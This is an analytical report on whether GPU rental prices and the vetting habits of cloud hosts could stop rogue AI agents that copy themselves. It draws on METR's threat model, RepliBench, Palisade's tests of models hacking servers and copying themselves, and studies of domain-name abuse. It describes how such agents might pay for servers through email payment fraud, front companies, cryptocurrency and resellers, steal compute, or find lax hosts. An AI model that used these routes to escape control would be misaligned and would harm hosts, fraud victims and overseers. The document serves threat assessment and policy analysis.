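An agent with no sponsor has to earn enough to cover its costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) writes this condition as E[R] ≥ C_op, where E[R] is the agent's expected income over some period and C_op is its total spending over the same period. C_op covers running the model, paid tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failed attempts. For an agent that runs its own model on a rented server, the cost of running the model and the cost of servers and storage are mostly the same bill, which depends largely on the GPU price.

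Above break-even, the agent can spend its surplus on more servers. Suppose each server earns $20,000 a month after all costs except rent, and the agent spends it all on the next month's rent. The number of servers is then multiplied each month by $20,000 divided by the monthly rent per server. The last column shows how many servers hosts would have to detect to stop this growth, if they shut those servers down at the start of each month and keep the rent.

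| Price per GPU-hour | Change in number of servers each month | Share hosts must shut down each month |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | +101% | 50% |
| $2.35 | +46% | 31% |
| $3.28 | +4% | 4% |
| $8.00 | −57% | none |

At $1.70, the agent doubles its servers every month, and hosts have to catch half of them each month to hold the number steady. At $3.28, it needs about 16 months to double, and catching one server in 24 each month is enough. Qu and colleagues describe the same contest as a race in which an agent's line of copies survives if it starts new copies faster than others can take them down.

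The $20,000 figure is invented, and it shows the effect of price at its largest. An agent earning $100,000 a month per server would double its servers every month even at $8, while one earning $5,000 would go broke at every price in the table. Cheap GPUs determine whether an agent grows or fails only if its earnings fall somewhere between those amounts.

It is hard to tell where real agents would fall. Qu and colleagues find little evidence that agents can support themselves for long. In one of their examples, an agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, which would have paid for less than ten hours of an H100 server at $2.60 per GPU-hour. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, the agent Manus completed 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. But both results date from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal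 since.

Several agents can share one server and its rent, because a model running on it can answer many requests at once. Qu and colleagues cite the developer MiniMax, which says its M2.5 model costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. An eight-GPU server costs $20.80 an hour at $2.60 per GPU, so about twenty agents would have to share it for each one's share of the rent to match that figure.

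### METR's model of rogue replication

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined how far rogue AI agents might spread. It found no barrier that would reliably stop them from multiplying. One way they might earn money is a common fraud in which criminals pose by email as a colleague or supplier to get a payment redirected. METR estimated that agents that captured 5% of this business would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

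METR saw two main ways for agents to turn that money into GPUs. They could get data-centre chips through front companies, since basic identity checks would probably not stop them, or buy gaming GPUs from ordinary shops. METR estimated that gaming GPUs made up about 10% of the computing power then available for inference. Its researchers disagreed about whether rogue agents would ever reach 10,000 H100s.

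At METR's level of income, the rental price could determine whether agents reached that mark. If they earned $200 million a year and spent it all on rent, they could keep about 2,900 H100s running at $8 an hour, 7,700 at the late November 2026 price of $2.95, and 11,400 at $2. With $100 million, they would fall short at every price in the first table. These are upper limits, because fraud costs money and hosts would shut down some of the machines.

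Money would limit rogue agents more than supply would, at least outside a severe shortage. Renting 10,000 H100s would hardly move the market price, since that is less than 0.5% of the Hopper chips that Omdia estimates Nvidia's 12 largest customers received in 2024. But 10,000 H100s fill 1,250 servers, so agents would have to negotiate with sales teams or split their orders among many hosts.

The rental price is now almost back to where it was when METR wrote, at about $3 per GPU-hour. The models an agent could run on those chips have changed far more. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January. An agent can download an open-weight model instead of stealing a lab's weights, so renting servers has become a larger share of the work it has left.

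*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the leading laboratories have reduced the role of replication in their safety rules. Anthropic at first treated the ability to replicate as a threshold for stricter safeguards. In 2024 it made replication a checkpoint that did not require those safeguards, and in 2026 it removed replication from its thresholds altogether. OpenAI moved replication from the abilities it tracks to a research category, so a model's ability to replicate no longer delays its release.

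### Have agents shown that they can buy compute?

The most detailed tests come from *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations the AI Security Institute published in 2025. They break replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or compute, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running. Tasks include opening an account with a cloud company, handling cryptocurrency, and passing a simple identity check. The institute ran the tests in a closed environment and simulated outside services, such as cloud companies and payment processors, wherever it could.

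The institute tested seven leading models. The best had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on nine of them in their hardest versions. The models were good at navigating cloud companies' websites, choosing a server of the right size and making cryptocurrency payments. All of them failed the identity check completely, but the institute expected later models to do much better on it because image generation was improving quickly.

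By the summer of 2025, scores had risen further. On a subset of 11 evaluations in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 had succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two newer models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The table shows the highest score in each area among the five leading models in the third quarter of 2025.

| Ability | Highest score |
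|---|---|
| Obtaining compute | 84% |
| Obtaining weights | 80% |
| Keeping access to a machine | 70% |
| Installing a copy on a machine | 46% |

Obtaining compute was therefore the easiest part for the leading models. The report does not give a separate score for the identity check, so models may still be weak there despite the 84%. The institute warns that its tasks are simplified and that a real agent would have to complete many steps in a row without being noticed. Some failures may also have been refusals, because a few models realised they were in a simulation and would not continue. Models in late 2026 would probably score higher, since newer models are far better at the related tasks that Air and colleagues tested.

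*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (September 2026) describes software agents that come closer to covering their costs from earnings. They rent servers on a commercial marketplace and pay in Bitcoin. A person starts the first agent, and each copy inherits a set of economic rules from its parent. The researchers tested the agents on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server marketplace before any full-scale live deployment. The agents run a file-distribution network, which needs only ordinary servers. An agent running a large language model would have to earn much more to pay for its GPUs.

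None of these tests had an agent earn money, rent a GPU from a real host and use it to run a copy of itself. The separate steps look increasingly feasible, but the tests can't show how often a real agent would complete all of them or how long it would last.

### Stolen machines have no rental price

An agent that can break into other people's computers may not need to rent compute. In Air and colleagues' experiment, the AI safety group Palisade Research told models to break into a server, copy a full set of weights onto it and start the copied model. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The open-weight models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B.

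| Model | Released | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | n/a | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | n/a | 33% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused, which is the right choice for estimating what a rogue agent could do. The exclusion makes a large difference for GPT-5.4, which refused 46 of 82 times. In a separate trial, Qwen3.6-27B spread through three more machines in different countries in under three hours, with no human help after the first instruction.

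The targets were easy because each had one deliberate weakness and no further defences, and the researchers had supplied the GPUs. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an AI-driven worm on a more varied network of 33 machines, also with common weaknesses built in. The worm copied itself to an average of 62% of the machines over a week. Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost of each additional machine at zero, because the victims supply the computing power.

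Rental prices still matter because stealing compute isn't always that easy. Most computers don't have a GPU that can run a capable model. In Guan and colleagues' design, infected machines without one had to send their requests to machines that had one. An owner who notices the theft can also take the machine back, whereas a paying customer can usually keep it until the rental ends. An agent that needs many good GPUs for months would still gain from renting, and it could rent some and steal others.

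High rents may also push some agents from renting GPUs to stealing them, since a stolen H100 saves the agent $8 an hour when rents are high and $2 when they are low. This would reduce how much high prices help to contain rogue agents.

Cheap household devices could also let an agent run a model without renting GPUs, though for now only very slowly. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested models for Anthropic on hardware such as television boxes. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, gives some of the details. Fifteen boxes at about $55 each ran a 26-billion-parameter model at 0.39 tokens per second. Together they cost about $825, less than a tenth of one month's rent for an H100 server at $1.70 per GPU-hour. But the model needs 43 minutes to write 1,000 tokens, and an agent may write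 far more than that in a single task.

In a simplified test with a security measure removed, the much stronger GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. Models small enough to run on such devices could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Such replicators might double in number every few days, but each copy would be much slower than an agent on a rented GPU.

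### Cheaper models can outrun the market

Software improvements may lower an agent's costs faster than the rental market does. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates from historical prices that the cost of reaching a fixed score on various tests fell by a factor of five to ten each year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the researchers looked only at open models, where competition keeps profits small, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. They estimate that better algorithms alone cut the cost by a factor of about three each year.

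*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a figure of 3.22 (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75) from the same research, for a test of graduate-level science questions, so the two figures are not independent. Both are based on the cost of answering exam questions, which is a rough guide to the cost of running an agent for weeks.

By October 2025, the on-demand H100 price had fallen over two years to about a third of its $8 peak, which increased the work a dollar could buy by roughly as much as one year of better algorithms. Advertised prices rose 36% over the following year. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3.22 a year, they would offset that rise in a little over three months, or in two to nine months across the estimate's interval. The H100's price was almost the same in late 2026 as in late 2024, but with two years of such improvement the same rent would buy about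 ten times as much work of a fixed quality.

In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-122B needed two H100s and succeeded in 19% of runs, while the newer and smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% on a single A100. At 2025 prices of $2.60 an hour for an H100 and $1.65 for an A100, the monthly rent falls from about $3,800 to $1,200. The samples were small and the two models used different software to carry out their actions, so luck or the software may explain part of the difference in success, but the newer model still needed less hardware.

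Newer chips also give an agent more output per dollar, despite their higher rents. SemiAnalysis reports that Blackwell chips can produce 30 times as many tokens per second on demanding work as Hopper chips did a year earlier. In late November 2026, renting a B200 (a Blackwell chip) cost 3.2 times as much as renting an H100 (a Hopper chip). An agent that got the full 30-fold improvement would pay about 90% less per token than with an H100 running the previous year's software. An agent renting a single server may not get the full improvement, because the largest models run best on bigger systems.

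Some agents may not need a data-centre chip. Puri (2026) collected test results for more than 5,000 models and found that abilities once limited to the largest systems had spread to models that run on consumer devices. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models running on one gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could match the best models of 6 to 12 months before. It said the real gap might be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on tests. For $2,500, an agent could instead rent one H100 for about seven weeks at $2 an hour.

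All these savings apply to a fixed level of ability, which may not be enough for a rogue agent. If everyone can run the same model cheaply, customers will pay less for its work, and companies will use better models to detect the agent's frauds and protect their machines. The agent may have to keep upgrading to keep earning. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, as developers made them larger and had them reason more before answering. An agent that has to stay near the frontier could therefore face growing bills even as cheaper models improve, and the price of a GPU-hour would still seriously limit it.

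## Do hosts check customers less when machines stand idle?

A host with idle machines has a reason to check customers less, because it loses income when it turns one away. Falling prices give it a reason to check more, since a customer who pays little isn't worth much risk. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the host could lose from a bad customer, and recent American rules have raised that potential loss mainly for companies that supply computing to China.

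### Accept or refuse?

Suppose a customer whom the host can't vouch for asks to rent a GPU. Let p be the hourly price and a the avoidable hourly cost of running the GPU. Let L be the host's expected hourly loss from unpaid bills, legal penalties and lost business if it accepts this customer.

If the GPU would otherwise stand idle, refusing earns nothing and accepting earns p − a − L, so the host gains by accepting when p − a > L. A full host with a verified customer waiting at the same price can earn p − a without the risk, so it gains by refusing whenever L is above zero.

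If a is $0.50, the higher of the earlier estimates for an H100, an idle host would accept an expected loss of up to $1.50 an hour at a price of $2, but only $0.50 at a price of $1. Hosts therefore vet customers less strictly when machines are idle, although a lower price by itself has the opposite effect.

Most hosts rent out some but not all of their capacity. Let q be the chance that a verified customer takes the GPU if the host refuses the doubtful one. The host gains by accepting the doubtful customer when (1 − q)(p − a) > L. The table shows the largest expected hourly loss a host would tolerate.

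| Price per GPU-hour | No other customer (q = 0) | Even chance of one (q = 0.5) | Almost certain of one (q = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.25 | $0.03 |
| $2.00 | $1.50 | $0.75 | $0.08 |
| $2.95 (late November 2026) | $2.45 | $1.23 | $0.12 |
| $8.00 (2023 peak) | $7.50 | $3.75 | $0.38 |

A host that was almost full at $8 would accept an expected loss of $0.38. The same host with no other customers at $2 would accept about four times as much, so a price fall like the one from 2023 to 2024 should loosen vetting overall. The idle host would be stricter than the almost full host at $8 only if its price dropped below $0.88. Some sales did go that low, including the 40-cent sales Evan Conrad recalls.

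An eight-GPU server rented for 30 days uses 5,760 GPU-hours, so a tolerance of $1.50 an hour comes to $8,640 over the rental. If a dangerous customer would cost the host $1 million, a host with idle machines that charges $2 an hour would accept anyone whose chance of being dangerous was below about 0.9%. At $1 an hour, the limit would be about 0.3%.

L includes only the host's own losses. A rogue agent that pays on time, attacks strangers and leaves no trail back to the server causes the host almost no loss, so even a host with no idle machines has little reason to look for it. At the other extreme, a host should refuse a customer in any market if accepting them would probably send its directors to prison. Idle machines change the decision only for customers between these extremes.

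A host that worries mainly about unpaid bills may prefer an anonymous customer who prepays in cryptocurrency to a named one with a credit card, because a customer can dispute a card charge weeks later but can't reverse a cryptocurrency payment in the same way. Unpaid bills also matter less to a host with idle machines, because it loses only the avoidable cost. At a price of $2, such a host breaks even if a quarter of its doubtful customers pay, compared with half at $1.

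A questionable customer can also offer more than the market price, and a host whose machines are all rented gains by accepting if the extra payment is greater than L. A shortage would therefore keep out poor agents more reliably than rich ones, although an unusually high offer from a stranger might make a host suspicious.

### The cost of checking

The choice described so far depends on the host already knowing how trustworthy a customer is. Finding out takes staff time or a fee to an identity-checking company, and some honest customers give up when a host asks for documents.

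Suppose a check costs $10 per applicant and catches 80% of dangerous customers, but also drives away 5% of honest ones. Suppose also that one applicant in 1,000 is dangerous and would cost the host $100,000. These numbers are invented. The table applies them to a 30-day rental of an eight-GPU server, still with an avoidable cost of $0.50 per GPU-hour.

| Host | Expected benefit of checking an applicant | Expected cost |
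|---|---|---|
| Full, price $2 | $80 | $10 |
| Idle, price $2 | $73 | $442 |
| Idle, price $1 | $78 | $154 |

The full host replaces anyone who gives up with the next customer in the queue, so the check costs it only the $10 fee, which hardly matters for a rental of this size. The idle host loses $8,640 each time an honest customer leaves. At $2, it would gain from checking only if that drove away fewer than about one in 140 honest customers.

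The cost of a check matters more for short rentals. A five-hour rental of one server at $2 per GPU-hour earns the host $60 after avoidable costs, and a $10 check uses up a sixth of that. The host could spread the cost over later rentals if the customer came back, but it can't count on that with a new account. Hosts therefore have the least reason to check small, short rentals, whether or not they have idle machines.

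A busy host might also check customers badly. If hundreds of people apply for ten servers, its staff may approve the first ten whose payment clears. The full host in the table can afford a careful check, but nothing forces it to do one.

### Hosts with little left to lose

A host close to bankruptcy can ignore part of a possible loss, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a customer has a 0.5% chance of causing a $1 million loss over a 30-day rental of eight GPUs. For a healthy host, the expected loss L is $0.87 per GPU-hour. A host with only $50,000 left would lose at most that amount, so its L is about $0.04. At a price of $1, only the failing host would accept the customer.

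A low price reduces what each customer is worth, so a host loses less by turning one away. But if the low price lasts, it also uses up the money that a host would lose by being careless, which weakens the case that low prices make hosts stricter. Hosts that borrowed heavily in 2023 and rented below full cost in 2025 would have faced both effects. Criminal penalties are a partial remedy, since directors remain liable for their own crimes after the company has failed.

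### What hosts ask of new customers

Cloud companies' checks on new customers were already light before the H100 reached the rental market. In September 2021, the US Department of Commerce asked the public how cloud companies identified their customers. According to the 21 comments summarised in the department's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), cloud companies did not all collect the same data before opening an account, but they normally required an email address and a payment method.

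The department believed that many companies also collected customers' names, addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. But collecting a name doesn't show that it is real. Egan and Heim noted in 2023 that American cloud companies had no duty to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI computing.

The 2024 glut therefore can't have created light vetting, though it may have discouraged hosts from tightening their checks. The 2021 comments covered cloud companies in general, so small GPU hosts may have asked customers for more information or less. This evidence also doesn't show whether hosts changed their checks between 2023 and 2026.

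Even a simple identity check could make a large difference. In the AI Security Institute's tests of early 2025, leading models could choose a server and pay in cryptocurrency, but all failed the identity check. A host that asked only for an email address and a payment would not have stopped any of them at that step. Newer models may well pass the same check, so a host would need to keep improving it. Some marketplaces for ordinary servers also accept Bitcoin, as the self-copying file-distribution agents of September 2026 show, so an agent can use them without a bank account.

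The best-documented tightening of access in 2026 was a commercial change. Some of the largest neoclouds stopped renting out single servers, which shut out any agent that wanted only one, even if their identity checks stayed the same.

Hackers were also abusing rented servers before the glut. The Department of Commerce describes foreign hackers who used American cloud services to steal trade secrets, spy and target critical infrastructure, then moved quickly to replacement servers. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not track their customers' identities, which made it harder for investigators to identify the hackers. The department gives no count of such cases by year, and most of this activity would not have needed GPUs. These cases show that criminals could get past hosts' checks, but not whether it was easier when hosts had spare machines.

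### Legal duties that raise the risk

A law can make hosts stricter by raising L. Recent US measures mainly target foreign hackers and China's access to advanced chips, so they would catch a rogue AI agent only by accident.

The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024 would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. If the customer is a company, the host would also have to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of it or has substantial control over it. Each host would design its own procedure, with a minimum set of data:

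- name and address
- means and source of payment
- email address and telephone number
- internet addresses used to reach the account

The proposal also covers American resellers and free trials, which would close two easy routes to a small amount of computing. But a host would have to verify only foreign customers' data, and could collect the same data from Americans without checking it. A rogue agent could therefore pose as an American, and the proposal would stop it only if the host could tell that it was lying. Some commenters had already warned that malicious users would know how to avoid identity checks.

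The department put the total cost of compliance at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the department didn't know how many companies the rule would cover. It assumed about 20 for the low figure and 1,837 for the high one, or roughly $14,000 to $93,000 per company. For a host with 100 GPUs rented all year, that is between 2 and 11 cents per GPU-hour. For a host with 10,000, it is about a tenth of a cent at most. Identity rules therefore cost small hosts the most per GPU-hour, but even 11 cents is much less than the $1.50 that a host gains from renting out an idle GPU for an hour at $2.

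In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, published eleven warning signs for companies that deal in advanced chips. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tells them to be suspicious of a customer that has almost no online presence, won't reveal where its headquarters are, or orders business quantities of chips from a home address. Another warning sign is a host that can't confirm that its users aren't headquartered in China. For new customers, BIS recommends checking when the company was incorporated, who owns it, and whether its line of business fits the order.

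A front company that an agent had set up a month earlier would fail several of these checks. But most of the guidance is for companies that sell chips, and it mainly addresses AI training that could help the Chinese military or weapons programmes. A host has no obvious reason to apply it to somebody renting one server for a weekend.

The guidance is more useful on deliberate ignorance. Many export rules apply only to a company that knows about a violation, which can discourage checks because a host that asks no questions may seem not to be liable. BIS therefore forbids companies to "self-blind" to avoid needing a licence, and the 2024 proposal would treat deliberately avoiding the facts as knowing them. Companies that break the export rules risk civil or criminal penalties. BIS can also put foreign companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, even if they have broken no rule.

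The newest measure took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting chips in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies now need a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies if a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive.

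"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing speed that BIS uses for export controls. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. A server with eight of them is about 1% of that, so an agent could stay far below the limit, as it could with the earlier proposals for large training runs.

This rule offers some evidence on what makes hosts give up customers. Parekh describes Chinese companies that rented advanced chips through data centres in Southeast Asia. The shortage meant that hosts could easily have replaced these customers for much of 2026, yet the 300 megawatts in 凤凰网's report returned to the market only after the law changed. This suggests that a shortage alone doesn't make hosts refuse customers whom a government considers dangerous.

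The evidence is limited, because these customers were probably well known to the hosts and may have had long contracts. The hosts may also have believed the business was entirely legal, in which case they saw L as close to zero and no shortage would have changed their minds. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, so the hosts' view may have been reasonable.

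By raising L for Chinese customers, the rule also leaves some hosts with idle machines. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold need a licence by about February 17, 2027 to continue. A host that loses its main tenant will have more reason to accept other doubtful customers, including front companies for the former tenant.

### Competition and vehicle emissions tests

The state of New York hires private garages to test whether cars pollute too much. Like hosts, the garages are supposed to enforce a public rule on the customers who provide their income. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, used 28 million tests from 11,423 garages to see whether those with more competitors passed more cars. The price of a test was fixed, so a garage couldn't attract drivers by charging less, but it could attract them by passing cars that should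 fail, and a satisfied driver might bring in repair work for years.

With each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, the pass rate was 0.07 percentage points higher. Controlling for the area and the car's model, age and mileage raised the estimate to 0.09 points. Since 93% of cars passed, an increase of 0.07 points means one more car passes out of every 100 that would otherwise fail.

A higher pass rate could have innocent causes, such as better-maintained cars in busy areas. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as garages run by a police department or telephone company. These had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. The effect was also concentrated in cars built before 2001, whose test was easier to manipulate, and almost disappeared for newer cars. It was close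 to zero for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switched garages.

New garages responded most strongly to competition. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points at established garages and by about 0.29 at new ones. With no competitors nearby, new garages were stricter than established ones by almost a percentage point, and they became more lenient only with about five competitors. They also had good reason to be desperate for customers, since 40% of them closed within a year.

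This suggests that new GPU hosts whose customers can easily leave are the most likely to relax their checks. A neocloud with one large tenant on a five-year contract is more like the police garage. The risk should be greatest among the many small hosts that opened between 2023 and 2025 and rented machines by the hour, and on marketplaces where hosts compete for the same renter.

The comparison has weaknesses. GPU hosts can compete legally by cutting prices, which the garages could not do, and they cut them heavily during the glut. Drivers of polluting cars want what the rule forbids, while most GPU renters only want to start work quickly and would accept a two-minute check. Bennett and colleagues also counted competitors, not idle mechanics. They considered the possibility that garages without competitors had longer queues, which would leave mechanics less time to help a car pass, so fewer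 cars would pass even if nobody intended to be strict.

The effect of competition is also modest compared with the fraud that already exists. Earlier studies that Bennett and colleagues cite estimate that 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail an emissions test pass because of fraud, and each extra competitor adds one more car in 100. If GPU rental works in a similar way, competition would make weak vetting somewhat worse, but a rogue agent needs only one lenient host, and lenient hosts would already have been easy to find.

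Stricter rules may not fix this by themselves. *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, by Pierce and Snyder, found that when a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the vehicles that should have been newly at risk of failing passed immediately after the change. Unless somebody tests them, hosts could treat an identity rule the same way, by accepting a blurred photograph or an unchecked company name.

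### Cheap domain names and abuse

Domain names, such as example.com, are a better test of what low prices do. Criminals need many of them for phishing scams, such as fake bank pages, because security companies soon block each name. They buy the names from registrars, companies that set their own prices, discounts and checks on customers.

For *INFERMAL*, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) collected 534,000 web addresses that three phishing blocklists had reported between August 2023 and January 2024. After removing hacked websites and other innocent names, they were left with about 28,000 domains that criminals had registered themselves, through 157 registrars. They used regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to relate the number of malicious domains to 73 features of the registrars and the domain endings they sold.

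| Feature | Associated change in malicious domains |
|---|---|
| $1 lower price | +6.6% |
| $1 larger discount | +49% |
| Free services such as web hosting | +88% |
| Automated registration or account creation through software | +401% |
| Strict registration restrictions | −63% |

The price figure comes from the Internet Society's *Exposing the Roots of Phishing DNS Abuse*, an article about the same study. Discounts may matter so much more than ordinary prices because they usually apply to the first year, and a phisher abandons the domain long before renewal is due. Free trial credits for GPUs could attract short-lived accounts for the same reason.

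Automated access had the largest effect in the study and was associated with about five times as many malicious domains. Criminals often register names in batches, and software lets them do so quickly. A rogue agent trying to start many copies of itself would also benefit from a host that let software open accounts and rent servers. But honest developers like such access too, and registrars that offer it may differ from others in ways the study didn't measure.

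Nosyk and colleagues also compared malicious domains with a sample of legitimate ones. Discounts attracted criminals more than they attracted honest customers. Restrictions made a domain about 19% less likely to be malicious, a much smaller effect than the 63% drop in the number of malicious domains. The two models measure different things, but the gap may mean that restrictions also drive away many honest buyers. An idle host is reluctant to check customers because it could lose honest ones.

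These results are associations, and the habits of a few companies could have a large influence on them, because the 20 most abused registrars accounted for almost 84% of the malicious domains. The selection of domains may also hide the worst registrars. To be sure that a criminal had registered a name, Nosyk and colleagues kept only names that somebody had disabled at the domain level within a month, so a registrar that ignored every complaint would appear to have less abuse than it did. The study was a project of ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system and also funded the work, according to ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025).

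The main limitation in applying the study to hosts is that it measures where criminals buy domains and doesn't show that registrars relax their checks when sales are slow. A registrar can't run out of names the way a host can run out of GPUs, so it always loses a sale when it refuses a customer, as a host with idle machines does. The domain market therefore resembles a permanent glut, and studying it can show what happens during a glut but not how vetting changes when one ends.

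The differences between domain registrars are encouraging, because they show that a seller with unlimited stock can still choose to be careful. Aaron, Strutt and Rose, in *Malicious Actors Accounted for as much as 20%*, report that 8.5 million of the nearly 85 million generic domains registered in 2025 were on blocklists by mid-May 2026. They project that the final share may be closer to 20%. The study behind those figures, Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market*, blames sales practices that reward volume, but it also found that some registrars grew without attracting an unusual amount of abuse.

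In an older case, the Chinese registry that runs the .cn domain ending tightened its requirements and raised its minimum price from 12–15 cents to $10. Spammers moved to other endings, according to earlier research that Nosyk and colleagues cite. Both changes happened together, so the case doesn't show how much each one contributed.

Rogue agents also need what they buy for longer than phishers do. Nosyk and colleagues found that the speed of takedowns had little effect on the number of malicious domains, probably because a fake bank page can collect passwords within hours. An agent running a model needs its server for as long as it wants to keep working, so a host that accepted it by mistake but noticed and cut it off within a day would hurt it much more than a fast registrar hurts a phisher. Weak checks at sign-up therefore matter less if a host monitors its machines well, though rogue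 agents are harder to notice.

### Hosts that choose criminal customers

Some hosting companies, known as bulletproof hosts, attract customers by ignoring complaints about them. They can charge more than ordinary hosts because criminals have few alternatives. In the accept-or-refuse model, their customers pay a premium greater than L. Such a host would rather rent to a criminal at $4 an hour than to an honest customer at $2, even when all its machines are in use, so its tolerance doesn't depend on a glut.

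The business is harder to copy with GPUs. An ordinary web server is cheap enough to abandon if the police get close, but an owner who has an eight-GPU H100 server seized loses about $285,000. Anyone buying many such servers also has to deal with chip suppliers and data centres, which may ask questions.

A reseller avoids most of this expense. It can rent servers from respectable hosts under its own name, pass them on to customers it doesn't identify, and lose little more than its account if somebody complains. The foreign resellers the Commerce Department describes were in a similar position, though the department doesn't accuse them all of helping criminals on purpose. Idle machines could help such a reseller, because a host that badly needs the income has less reason to ask who the final users are.

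## Is a blockade harder to enforce in a glut or in a shortage?

A blockade is probably harder to enforce in a glut, at least against an agent that wants to rent a server or two. More hosts have idle machines, and each loses more by refusing a customer. A shortage makes renting slower and more expensive, but it also encourages customers to sublet their machines and gives agents more reason to steal computing power. In either market, a few careless hosts can defeat a blockade that most hosts enforce.

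### One lax host

Suppose an agent applies to n hosts, and let q now stand for the chance that any one host admits it. If the hosts decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one admits the agent is 1 − (1 − q)^n. Sarı's price index tracks 75 providers. If each had a 2% chance of admitting the agent, the chance that at least one would admit it would be 78%.

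The table also shows the result for 20 hosts and for 209, the number of GPU clouds that Nanos, Nishball and Shen tracked in November 2025.

| Chance that each host admits the agent | 20 hosts | 75 hosts | 209 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 7% | 19% |
| 1% | 18% | 53% | 88% |
| 2% | 33% | 78% | 99% |

These values of q are illustrative, because hosts don't publish how often they admit customers they should have refused. With 75 hosts, each would have to admit fewer than about one such agent in 1,500 to keep the agent's overall chance of admission below 5%.

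Hosts also differ in how well they vet customers, and for any given average q, uneven vetting makes a blockade easier to get through. If 74 hosts never admitted the agent and the last one admitted it half the time, the agent would get in half the time. The average q would be 0.67%, for which the formula gives 39%. Better checks at the 74 careful hosts wouldn't help, since they already keep the agent out.

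With a shared blacklist, hosts would no longer decide independently. If the first host to refuse the agent warned all the others, and they recognised it, the agent would get only one attempt and its chance of finding a host would fall from 78% to 2%. A blacklist therefore works only if new identities are hard to obtain, because an agent with 75 convincing identities would get 75 attempts and be back at 78%.

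Common suppliers have a similar effect. If all 75 hosts used the same identity-checking company, and it had a 2% chance of passing the agent, the agent would have a 2% chance of being able to rent from all 75 and would otherwise get in nowhere. Some providers in a price index may also resell the same machines, in which case one owner's refusal covers several of them. Dependence can also help the agent, because a refusal may reveal which document looked suspicious, and the agent can correct it before the next application.

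A lax host matters more the larger it is. A host with 100 GPUs can supply only twelve eight-GPU servers. That is plenty for an agent trying to survive, but it is about 1% of the 10,000 H100s in METR's model of rogue replication. To reach that scale, agents would need a large lax host or many small ones.

### What a glut changes

A blockade is harder to enforce in a glut because more hosts have machines to rent and, by the accept-or-refuse model, each will tolerate a riskier customer. Half the hosts that SemiAnalysis asked in early 2026 were sold out. If a shortage similarly cuts the number of hosts with free machines from 75 to 38, and also halves each host's chance of accepting the agent (q) from 2% to 1%, the agent's chance of renting from at least one host falls from 78% to 32%.

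That is a big difference for a single round of applications. But if the agent could apply again every month with a new identity, then on these numbers a shortage would mostly just delay it. The average wait would be about five weeks in the glut and just over three months in the shortage, and even in the shortage the agent would have a 90% chance of getting in within six months.

A shortage of data-centre chips also leaves other chips on the market. On November 5, 2026, Sarı could confirm that 10% of B300 listings and 30% of H100 listings were available, compared with 57% for the RTX 4090 gaming card. Real availability may have been higher, since some listings don't show whether the machine is free. An RTX 4090 rented for $0.48 an hour, or about $350 a month. The shortage would hardly have affected an agent whose model fits on one gaming card.

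Resale makes a blockade harder to enforce in a glut. The start-ups that resold their clusters in 2024 had never planned to rent out computing power, so they were unlikely to have staff to check customers or answer complaints. A marketplace could do that work for them, but an owner who found a customer privately would have nobody to do it.

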